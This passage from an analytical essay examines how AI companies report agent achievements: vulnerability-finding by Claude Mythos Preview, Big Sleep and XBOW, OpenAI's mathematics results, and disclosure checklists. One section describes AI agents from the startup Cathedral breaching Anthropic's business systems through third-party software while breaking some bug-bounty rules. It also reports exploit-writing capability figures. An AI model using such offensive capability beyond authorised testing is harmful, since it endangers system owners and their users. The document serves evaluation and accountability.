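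The objection is right about the full checklist, and a company shouldn't have to run a trial before it announces that its agent fixed a particular bug. But the objection is weaker for success rates. In the invented study, the slow part is reviewing 160 fixes, which would take 80 hours at 30 minutes each. A company that wants to know how often its agent succeeds has to do that review anyway, and counting the crashes, timeouts and rescues already in its logs adds little time. Outsiders can also check reports in a reasonable time. Goldacre and colleagues needed one to seven hours per trial, and researchers have begun to test whether AI can take over such work. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, for example, had language models check trial reports against CONSORT-AI.

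A more serious drawback is that a company that registers its studies can no longer choose which result to headline once a study is done. It might have to report 52% while a competitor that registered nothing advertises 78%. The press-release studies suggest that caution doesn't reduce coverage much, but they don't show how it affects sales.

Medicine had the same problem, and journals largely solved it by refusing to publish any trial that had not been registered. After the leading editors announced this rule in 2004, registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005, according to Turner and colleagues' follow-up. A legal requirement alone may achieve less. The United States made registration and reporting mandatory for many trials in 2007, but by the time of the follow-up it had left over $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected. AI companies can publish on their own websites, so journal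 editors cannot impose such a rule on them. Large customers could impose one by ignoring success rates from unregistered studies.

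## What security researchers must show, and how announcements compare

Security researchers seldom register their studies in advance, but the people who maintain a program can usually test a reported flaw themselves, and they have to understand it before they can fix it. So when an AI company announces flaws in other people's software, the company is not the only judge of whether those flaws are real.

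### How a claimed flaw gets accepted

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm. Someone who finds one normally reports it privately to the maintainers, so they can fix it before attackers learn about it, and publishes the details later. This is called coordinated disclosure. Finders usually set a deadline, because otherwise a maintainer could keep a flaw secret by never fixing it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, gave maintainers at most 135 days (90 plus 45).

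| Step | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | Somebody claimed a flaw on a certain date | Whether the flaw is real |
| Reproduction by the maintainer | The program misbehaves as described | Whether the misbehavior endangers anyone |
| Removal of duplicates | Nobody had already reported the same flaw | Whether someone knew of it and kept quiet |
| CVE identifier | An authorized organization accepted it as a vulnerability | How much it matters |
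| Severity rating | How bad the assessor thinks the consequences could be | Whether an attack would work in practice |
| Fix | The maintainers thought the code worth changing | Whether users have installed the new version |
| Publication | Anyone can check the details | How many searches found nothing |

CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, an international catalog that gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifying number. Several hundred organizations can assign these numbers, many of them software makers numbering flaws in their own products. An organization can assign a number without proof that anyone could exploit the flaw in practice.

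Maintainers can't simply refuse CVE numbers to trivial flaws either. Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts from autumn 2026 that his project considered dismissing all low-severity flaws. It decided against this because the CVE program has an appeals process, through which someone else would assign the number.

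Counting CVE identifiers can understate or overstate the number of bugs found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that Firefox's developers group the bugs they find themselves under shared identifiers, so one identifier in Firefox 150 covers 154 bugs. In Anthropic's public list of findings, at least four findings have two identifiers each.

Severity ratings depend on who assigns them. Mozilla rates a flaw "high" if ordinary browsing could trigger it and cause a dangerous kind of crash. Mozilla usually doesn't test whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. Firefox has several layers of defense, so one such flaw is normally not enough to take it over. The rating is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but a count of "180 high-severity flaws" doesn't mean that there are 180 ways to break into a computer.

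The process also depends on volunteers and small teams having time to do it. In May 2026 curl was receiving more than one security report per day, four to five times as many as in 2024. Since October 26 it has asked finders to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more people can help assess them. Attackers can read those reports too, but Stenberg accepts that risk because his team could no longer keep up.

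### Publishing a fingerprint first

Coordinated disclosure creates a problem for anyone who wants to announce results early. A company can't publish the details of an unfixed flaw, but readers can't check a claim without details. A cryptographic commitment partly solves this. It uses a hash, the same kind of fingerprint with which a company could register a study plan without revealing it:

1. The company writes its report and computes the report's hash.
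2. It publishes only the hash.
3. After the fix, it publishes the report.
4. Anyone can compute the hash of the published report and compare it with the earlier one.

If the report's hash matches the one the company published earlier, the company had exactly this report at that time, because nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Nobody can recover the report from the hash either, unless the report is so short and predictable that an attacker can guess its whole text and check the guess.

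In April, Carlini and colleagues published such hashes for the unfixed flaws they discussed, but acknowledged that the files behind the hashes "could be empty". A published hash shows that a file existed, but not that its contents are correct. It also doesn't show whether an agent or a person found the flaw, or how many attempts that took.

As with study plans, a company could commit to many findings and reveal only those that maintainers had confirmed. Anthropic's public ledger of commitments makes this harder. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash, and it marks withdrawn and duplicate findings. Readers can therefore count the commitments that never led to an accepted flaw.

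The ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026, while Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Anthropic commits only to findings it has reported or plans to report, so more than 30,000 candidates have no entry, and readers can't learn from the ledger how many of those were wrong. The ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. To prove that a finding existed on a certain day, an outsider would need a copy of the ledger that someone other than Anthropic saved on that day.

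### Mythos Preview from April to November

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to everyone because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could secure their software first. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had found "thousands" of further flaws of high or critical severity. At that time, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws.

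Human contractors had reviewed 198 of the reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that Anthropic had extrapolated from these 198 to thousands.

A sample of 198 reports would be large enough if it were random. The true rate of exact agreement would then probably be between 84% and 93%, whether there were 2,000 reports in total or 200,000. But Anthropic sent the flaws it considered most severe to the reviewers first, so agreement could be much lower for the rest. The reviewers may also have agreed more readily if they saw the model's rating before choosing their own.

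Anthropic (2026) has since published regular counts on a dashboard, which also includes findings by its other models. The following are from November 2.

| Stage | Findings | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without that review | 5,087 | 13.4% |
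| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Fixed | 629 | 1.7% |

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real, up from 90.8% of 1,900 in May. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports the security company Echo's caveat that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample and may have been the best candidates. The same caveat applies to the November figure, so multiplying 94.2% by 37,966 would probably overstate the number of real flaws.

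Still, by November the evidence for thousands of real flaws was strong, because about 6,000 findings would remain even if every unreviewed candidate were worthless. The evidence about severity was weaker. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that as of May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical and judged 90.6% of them valid. Those nearly 1,600 flaws were real, but not necessarily as severe as the model had rated them. Help Net Security wrote that the model's severity ratings for the flaws with published advisories "did not survive review".

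Anthropic also counts a finding as real, or a "true positive", even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because the code is hardly reachable. It explains that the reviewing firms can't know what the maintainers will decide. Three of its totals fell in November, mainly because many reported findings turned out to duplicate its other findings.

In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors would check every report before it went to a maintainer, and that Anthropic would say so if this changed. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings (63%) had gone out without the contractors' check, some because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic discloses this and warns that these reports may contain false positives.

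The 629 fixes are the most reliable count in the table, because maintainers rarely change code without a reason. But they understate what the models found, because they leave out flaws still waiting for a reviewer or a programmer. Dividing 629 by the 37,966 candidates therefore doesn't show that 98% of them were false. Among findings that had reached a maintainer, 12% had been fixed, and that share will rise as maintainers catch up.

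### What Firefox and curl found

Firefox's developers began working with Anthropic before Mythos Preview. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced 112 bug reports, and Carlini and colleagues write that all of them were true positives. A standard tool reliably detects this type of bug when the program runs, so the reports are very unlikely to be false. But Anthropic's earlier account acknowledged that not all of them were relevant to security. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla as saying that it fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148 as a result. A headline about the same batch of reports could therefore use either 112 or 22.

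Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, and rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In all of April it fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla was Anthropic's partner, but more than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and a company is unlikely to put that much work into fixing flaws that aren't real.

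The jump from 22 to 271 doesn't measure how much better the new model is, because after the first round Mozilla built its own scaffold, connected it to its bug-tracking system and ran many agents in parallel. It had already used this setup with Opus 4.6 to find what it called an impressive number of flaws. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so the gain was in how many the agents found and how quickly.

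The results for curl were much less impressive. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan the project's 178,000 lines of code and sent curl the results. According to Stenberg's posts, collected under *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), the model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, his team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the others, three were false alarms about documented behavior and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

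Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", since earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl and he saw no sign that this one was much better. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that others concluded instead that the model found little because curl is unusually secure.

Curl's later history casts doubt on that defense. By about the end of May, curl had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, at most one of which came from the scan. In October it brought a release forward because of what Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, called a "rather significant flaw". By November it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Some of these may have been in newer code, but curl evidently had more flaws in May than the scan found. Still, the comparison can't show that other models are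 better, because many researchers searched for months with different tools, while Mythos Preview was used for one scan.

In November Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities. It rated one medium and the rest low.

| Curl's verdict | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
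| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Acting on the completely wrong report would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, identified something worth fixing, which is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. Much of the apparent conflict between the company's high accuracy and the maintainers' low opinion may therefore arise because they count different things. The agent is good at noticing that code misbehaves but bad at judging whether anyone could be harmed. Curl had also recently tightened its criteria for calling something a vulnerability, so the 11% would have been somewhat higher a year earlier.

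### A better model or a bigger budget

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. It assessed the ability to exploit a known flaw separately from the ability to find an unknown one, and reached a different conclusion about each.

Mythos Preview showed a clear jump in the ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's defenses, so these exploits would not necessarily work against a real user, but both models had the same advantage. *Our evaluation of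 Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

Epoch AI considered the practical gain in finding flaws unclear. Among 21 notable organizations, the number of newly recorded high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so people were also searching much harder.

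A simple model shows how much the budget alone can do. Suppose a program contains 50 hidden flaws, and each run of an agent has a 0.2% chance of finding any given one. After N runs, the expected number found is

50 × (1 − 0.998^N).

The model would find about nine flaws in 100 runs and about 43 in 1,000. Somebody who spent ten times as much on the same model would find almost five times as many flaws, and could easily mistake the increase for a sign of a better model.

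Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's real advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter. The first seems well supported, since both Mozilla and curl reported few false alarms. The second looks doubtful after the 45 reports to curl, although Anthropic hasn't told curl exactly which model produced them.

Researchers who study fuzzers, which are programs that feed random inputs into software until it crashes, faced the same problem years earlier. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees and colleagues examined 32 papers that introduced or tested fuzzers and found problems in the experiments of every one. Their main recommendations apply to agents almost unchanged:

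- Repeat each test many times. Fuzzers depend on chance, so one run can favor the worse tool. Klees and colleagues used 30 runs.
- Give the competing tools equal time and computing, and run them long enough, because a tool that leads after an hour may be behind after a day.
- Count distinct real flaws, because one flaw can cause thousands of crashes. In one of their experiments, 57,142 crashes that a common method had counted as different came from only nine bugs.

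In *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, Schloegel and colleagues (2024) checked whether researchers had taken this advice by reviewing 150 papers and trying to reproduce the results of eight. Many papers still lacked proper statistical tests, and some claims could not be reproduced. They also warned against judging a tool by how many CVE identifiers its makers have collected, since people can request identifiers for flaws that hardly matter.

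By these standards, one of Anthropic's April experiments was fairly good. Carlini and colleagues gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview reached the most serious of five levels ten times, and Opus 4.6 never did. If the two were equally capable and the successes independent, Mythos Preview would get all ten only about once in 1,000 tries. The counts of less serious crashes, 595 for Mythos Preview and roughly 250 to 275 for Opus 4.6, are harder to interpret because several crashes may share one cause. A newer model may also cost more per run, so equal numbers of runs don't guarantee equal spending.

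Carlini and colleagues were also candid about the cost of their best-known find, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found it cost less than $50, but they warned that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. Their roughly 1,000 runs cost just under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. A better estimate of the cost of finding such a flaw is the full $20,000, or that amount divided by the number of findings that turned out to matter.

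To measure the gain in finding flaws, someone could give both models the same 20 projects and the same dollar budget, repeat the search several times, and have maintainers judge the combined reports without knowing which model wrote each one. The maintainers' time would be the scarcest resource, because at curl's pace of several hours for five reports, 1,000 reports could take hundreds of hours.

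### Big Sleep and XBOW

In August 2025 Google published a list of the first 20 vulnerabilities reported by its agent Big Sleep, before anyone had fixed them. Most were in widely used open-source programs. Google said that the agent had found and reproduced each one without human help, and that a human expert had checked each report before it went out. The announcement did not include the number of candidates the expert had rejected.

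Google had also begun a trial in which it names the affected product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of telling the maintainers. Anthropic's hashes reveal nothing about the product until the disclosure period ends. Google's approach lets outsiders ask the right maintainers whether they received a report, and see when a deadline has passed, but it also gives attackers a hint about where to look. Naming the product might reveal too much if the flaw is in an obscure program.

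A Big Sleep report may be accepted and still matter little. In autumn 2025 the volunteers behind FFmpeg, a program that processes video, complained about a report of a flaw in how it handled a format from a 1995 computer game. The flaw was real and they fixed it, but few people will ever open such a file. Google could correctly reply that attackers can send people files in old formats too, so the disagreement was about who should do the work of fixing such flaws.

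XBOW, a startup that builds an agent for testing websites and other online software, announced in June 2025 that the agent had reached first place in the US ranking on HackerOne. Companies use this platform to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The ranking is better evidence than a company's own test, because the owners of the affected systems judge the reports. XBOW also disclosed what had become of nearly 1,060 submissions:

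| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Accepted, but not yet fixed | 303 |
| Still waiting for a decision | 158 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative, but needing no fix | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Owners had accepted 41% of the submissions, including the 12% they had fixed. Counting duplicates, which are real flaws that somebody else reported first, raises the share to 60%. A company deciding whether to buy the agent would care about duplicates, because the agent would have found those flaws in its systems too, but someone measuring what the agent added to human researchers' work would leave them out.

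XBOW's first-place ranking shows that its agent and staff could together produce many useful reports, which matters a lot to companies with thousands of ordinary flaws. The staff reviewed the agent's findings before submitting them, as HackerOne's rules on automated tools required. The ranking doesn't show that the agent was more skilled than the best human, because HackerOne awards points for accepted reports, and an agent that can test hundreds of systems at once has an advantage over a person who spends a month on one difficult flaw.

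### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said that its agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how they got in through business software from other companies. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.

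*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a smaller intrusion, with limited access to its sales, human resources and IT systems. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, gives more of both accounts.

| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers reached | Meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and internal chats about advanced models | Limited parts of business systems, with some customers' contact details and basic account records, but no model weights, AI system code or customer conversations |
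| How long it took | Under 12 hours | Several days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software came first |
| How it ended | Cathedral reported the flaws | Monitoring had already flagged some of the activity, and Anthropic cut off access the same day |
| What it means | A wake-up call about the defense of America's most important technology | Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security |
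| Conduct | Access to data kept to the minimum | Cathedral broke some of the program's rules and did not disclose everything it had done |

The two accounts of what the researchers reached are mostly compatible. Anthropic had strong reason to deny an intrusion that hadn't happened, so its confirmation is very strong evidence that one did. Its statement that nobody reached the model weights is weaker evidence, because the company would like people to believe it. But Anthropic has the system logs, and Cathedral apparently didn't claim to have reached the weights, even though it would have gained from a more dramatic result.

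The dispute about time is over which work to count. If Anthropic is right, "under 12 hours" covers only the approach that worked and leaves out days spent on one that failed. A company worried about attackers should count both, although several days is still alarmingly fast. Anthropic's confirmation doesn't establish how much the agents did on their own. Its logs would show what happened inside its systems but not who at Cathedral chose the next step. Similarly, Anthropic could see only part of the human work behind the espionage campaign it reported in 2025.

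Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Post's request. He considered the findings significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but said nearly every company has this problem. His opinion is the best available evidence of how much the intrusion mattered because he had less at stake than either side, though he was judging Cathedral's own account.

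## Disclosure lists for AI agents, applied to six announcements

Clinical researchers and software maintainers worked out their reporting rules over decades. Mathematicians and AI researchers have only recently begun to write similar rules for agents, and no company has to follow them.

### What the mathematicians asked for

OpenAI announced on September 21, 2026, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It also introduced an outside group, AGMAI, to advise it on how to release such results. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group. Its nine members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood.

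OpenAI first approached some of AGMAI's members about joining an advisory board. According to AGMAI, they decided to form an independent group instead and invited the others. The members take no payment and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements.

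AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like, received more than 600 replies, and published its recommendations on September 29. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. The rest is for companies that do so anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it, the usual route of preprint, peer review and talks is enough. If nobody understands it yet, the company should disclose much more.

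OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later and wrote that it had drawn on this advice.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI supplied on October 6 |
|---|---|
| The model's name | A description, "internal frontier model" |
| The prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Summaries for the same ten |
| The time taken and estimated cost | Estimates in hours of ChatGPT Pro use, about three for the average result |
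| A formal proof, or a clear statement of how much is formalized | Complete Lean proofs for 42% of results, with more to follow |
| How many comparable problems the model failed to solve | The number it tried, about 4,000 |
| How the company chose the problems | No explanation in the announcement |
| An archive that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, with a public revision history |
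| Citations of earlier ideas, and readable papers | Papers of uneven quality, and a promise to do better next time |
| Money to help people understand the results | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |

The number of problems tried was the most valuable disclosure, and OpenAI had some reason to withhold it, because it implied a much lower success rate than the 45% it had given earlier. The missing prompts are harder to excuse. Dent reports that most results came from a single prompt, so publishing the others should have taken little work. If OpenAI used the same wording for most problems, it could have published that wording once. Readers could then have checked the prompts for mathematical hints.

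Some mathematicians thought these details missed the point. The Association for Human Mathematics objected the next day that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's central position by testing advanced problems on an internal model at all. AHM (2026) called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. OpenAI did reject AGMAI's opening request. It argued in its announcement that it needs to keep testing internal models on mathematics, and said it was working to release this one responsibly.

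But AGMAI wrote its other recommendations for exactly this situation, so the other disclosures are still useful when the first recommendation is rejected, though they can achieve less. While the model is unavailable, nobody outside OpenAI can give it 50 new problems and see how many it solves.

OpenAI changed its process again on October 26, when it announced three more discoveries. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organize groups to work through the results and advise on how to release them. This responds to AGMAI's wish for human understanding. It does less for disclosure, because experts can tell from a proof whether it is correct and new, but not how many other problems the model failed to solve.

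### Lists for other kinds of agents

AGMAI was writing about proofs, which other people can check without knowing how the agent found them. Readers have no similar way to check a claim that an agent ran a shop for a month. For these long, messy tests, Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators specify what human help they allow and how much, release the agent's logs, and analyze those logs to report what the agent did.

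A team should set its rule about help before the run. If it decides as it goes along, it will be tempted to step in whenever the agent gets stuck, and can later describe each rescue as a technical fix. The company should also release both the logs and an analysis of them, because few outsiders will read the records of 2,000 sessions, and without the logs readers have to rely on the episodes the company chose.

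For their audit of research agents, Ding and colleagues screened 125 candidate works, included 35, and read 26 of these closely enough to code them. Of those 26, 24 described systems that could be run. Only 38% of the 24 reported any method of checking whether their results were new. The same share had released random seeds or records of runs, while 83% had released code.

The paper warns that its coders disagreed more about novelty, autonomy and selection than about released materials. With only 24 systems, a few disagreements can change the percentages a lot. The 38% for novelty represents nine systems, so recoding two systems would change it to 29% or 46%. The gap between code (83%) and run records (38%) is more trustworthy, because both figures concern released materials.

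Ding and colleagues also looked for systems that ran in a closed loop, using the results of one experiment to choose the next without human help. Of the nine they found, seven only reran steps mechanically. The developers of another claimed it did more but had no outside check. The ninth, the only one with an externally validated loop, predates agents built on language models. The sample was small and mostly computational research, and newer systems may do better. But the finding shows why a reader who sees "closed loop" should ask what decided whether each experiment had worked.

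The paper ends with a checklist that gives, for each disclosure, the failure it guards against and the minimum acceptable evidence. The minimum is especially useful because without it, a company could satisfy an item like "discusses novelty" with one vague sentence.

### A combined list

The following list takes most of its items from these three sources. The success criterion and the comparator come from clinical trials.

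| Item | Least evidence that satisfies it | Claims that need it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model, the scaffold and the tools, and whether outsiders can use them | Success rates, comparisons |
| Attempts | The number of tasks, attempts per task and candidates, including crashes and timeouts | Success rates, and existence claims if the verifier makes mistakes |
| Selection | How the company chose the tasks and the published results, and whether it chose before seeing how the agent did | Success rates, comparisons |
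| Human help | The prompt, each intervention and its content, and who chose or finished the output | Autonomy |
| Success criterion | A definition that a stranger could apply, with the date the company settled on it | All |
| Verifier | Who or what checked the result, what they couldn't check, and who controlled publication | All |
| Comparator | The alternative's results on the same tasks with similar time and money | Comparisons |
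| Novelty | Where and when somebody searched, and the closest earlier work | Claims that a result is new |
| Total cost | Time and money for the whole project, including failures and human preparation | Comparisons, claims of savings |
| Records | Logs for a random sample of runs, public or open to an outside assessor, and a list of unintended events | Autonomy, success rates |

A claim that the work benefited somebody needs evidence from after the project, such as how many people use the repaired program, because a description of the run can't show what happened afterward.

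Few announcements need all ten items. If a reliable verifier has checked a result, disclosing the success criterion and the verifier is enough to show that the result exists. OpenAI's proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function comes close to this ideal. Leech and colleagues report that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's mathematical library, which leaves little room for a mistake about what the proof shows. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check.

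Another result from the same collection shows why a company should say exactly what was verified. The model proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results in the collection, and as of October 10 nobody had confirmed either. A mathematician who checked every line of the 62-page paper would have shown only that the conclusion follows if those two results are correct. AGMAI accepts formal proofs that assume standard results, as long as the company discloses those assumptions. A company that assumes its own new results should name them too.

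### Six announcements

The table below applies the list to six announcements discussed in earlier sections. It counts the companies' own longer reports and later updates, but not what journalists or critics found out. "Not needed" means the main claim doesn't depend on the item. The last column scores OpenAI's goal as Sam Altman stated it in October 2025, when the company could still have set the goal's terms in advance.

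| Item | OpenAI's mathematics | Anthropic's proteins | Anthropic's enzyme system | Anthropic's C compiler | Mythos Preview | OpenAI's research intern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Partly | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Not needed |
| Attempts | Partly | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Partly | Not needed |
| Selection | Partly | Disclosed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not needed |
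| Human help | Partly | Disclosed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not needed |
| Success criterion | Disclosed | Disclosed | Partly | Disclosed | Disclosed | Partly |
| Verifier | Partly | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Comparator | Not needed | Partly | Not needed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Novelty | Partly | Not needed | Disclosed | Not needed | Disclosed | Not needed |
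| Total cost | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not needed |
| Records | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not needed |

The mathematics release gets only one full mark. It gets "partly" for attempts because OpenAI published how many problems its model had tried, but not how many times it tried each one. Its mark for the verifier is an average across the papers. A result with a complete Lean proof deserves a full mark, but Fortnow notes that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification.

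Anthropic's enzyme announcement has the most debatable mark for human help. The preprint alone could justify full marks, but Anthropic's post, which reached far more people, left out the scientists' part in the later analysis. A company shouldn't get full credit for a disclosure that its main announcement contradicts.

The table scores what a company disclosed, not whether it was right, so the same column also has a full mark for novelty even though a biologist in Copenhagen already knew about the system. The agents had searched the literature, and Anthropic acknowledged the closest earlier work but couldn't have listed other people's unpublished findings.

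The Mythos Preview announcement gets full marks for its success criterion for a similar reason. Anthropic's definition of a real flaw is generous, but the company published it, so readers who prefer a stricter one know what to exclude. The announcement gets only "partly" for attempts because Anthropic gave the number of runs for some searches but not for the whole effort behind its 37,966 candidates.

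Carlini explained how he set up the agents that wrote the compiler, but he didn't list the times he stepped in, so the compiler doesn't get a full mark for human help. He also reported the computing cost of the whole project, which most developers don't do. That figure leaves out his own time, so the compiler gets "partly" for total cost.

The research intern does worst because Altman's statement named a date and a job title but no tasks, no threshold and no judge.

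Of the five finished projects, four get full marks for disclosing the system, four for the success criterion and four for the verifier. Only the protein campaign gets full marks for selection and for human help, and no project gets them for total cost or records. The companies described their results much better than they described how they got them. Ding and colleagues found something similar when they compared released code with released records of runs.

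Part of the explanation may be innocent. A company has the result at the end of a project, but it can report interventions and discarded runs only if somebody kept track of them from the start. Still, readers get better evidence that an agent did something than of how often it succeeds or how much it did alone, and headlines are often about the last two.

These marks can't show which company is more open, because four of the six announcements are Anthropic's and all six are unusually prominent. Adding up the marks would also be misleading, because an item's importance depends on the claim. For a claim about a success rate, a company that discloses everything except the number of attempts has left out the most important item. Other readers would mark some items differently, most likely selection, human help and novelty, which resemble the questions on which Ding and colleagues' coders agreed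 least.

### Reasons for withholding

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. The question is which of the ten items each reason covers.

**Unfixed flaws.** The logs of a run that found an unfixed flaw have to stay private for the same reason as the flaw's details. But the number of candidates, the reviewers' verdicts and the total cost don't help anyone break into a computer. Anthropic published many such figures for Mythos Preview while most of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed. The logs no longer need to stay private for this reason once most users have installed a fix.

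According to Scientific American, Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof, a model that solved three difficult competition problems in 2024. The mathematician Jim Portegies attributes this kind of secrecy to commercial interest. A company has a fair case for withholding a model's complete reasoning, because competitors could train their own models on it. That may be a good reason to accept the summaries AGMAI asks for instead, since they reveal much less.

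Companies have less reason to withhold the number of attempts. A competitor who learns that a model solved 372 of 4,000 problems is no closer to building that model. A low success rate may be embarrassing or worry investors, but readers have no reason to accept that as an excuse. AGMAI also made this item easy to meet by asking only how many comparable problems the model had failed to solve, not which ones.

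Prompts and scaffolds fall in between. A prompt of 30,000 tokens may contain months of an expert's work, and a company may want to sell it. The company could still disclose how long the prompt is, who wrote it and whether it contains advice about the particular task. Readers could then tell that an expert had helped, but they couldn't copy the prompt.

**Misuse.** A log that shows how an agent took over a server or designed something toxic could be dangerous even years later, so an outside assessor can read it instead of the public. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes rules for such work, including a secure space on the company's premises, disclosure of conflicts of interest, a way to settle disputes and terms for publication. An assessor with access to the logs could confirm in a few sentences how many attempts the company had made, how it had chosen the published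 results and whether the logs contained hints from staff.

The current assessors evaluate OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI would have to extend the arrangement to cover its claims about what agents have achieved. This would probably benefit the company too, because the people most likely to doubt a secret success are unlikely to take its word for it.

**Time.** Preparing thousands of logs for publication takes time, because someone has to remove passwords, private data and anything dangerous. A random sample avoids most of this work. Suppose a company wants to show that its agent found 372 results without mathematical hints. If each log takes an hour to read, an assessor would need 372 hours to check them all, but only 50 hours to check 50 chosen at random. If none of the 50 contained a hint, at most about 6% of the 372 results probably involved one. With only ten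 random logs, that limit would rise to about 26%. No such limit can be calculated if the company picks the logs itself.

Checking takes time, and a company that skips it often leaves the work to others. AGMAI points out that AI can now do much of the cleanup, such as searching for earlier work and rewriting a proof in ordinary mathematical style. It says companies should do this before release, because otherwise hundreds of mathematicians may each have to decipher the same badly written papers.

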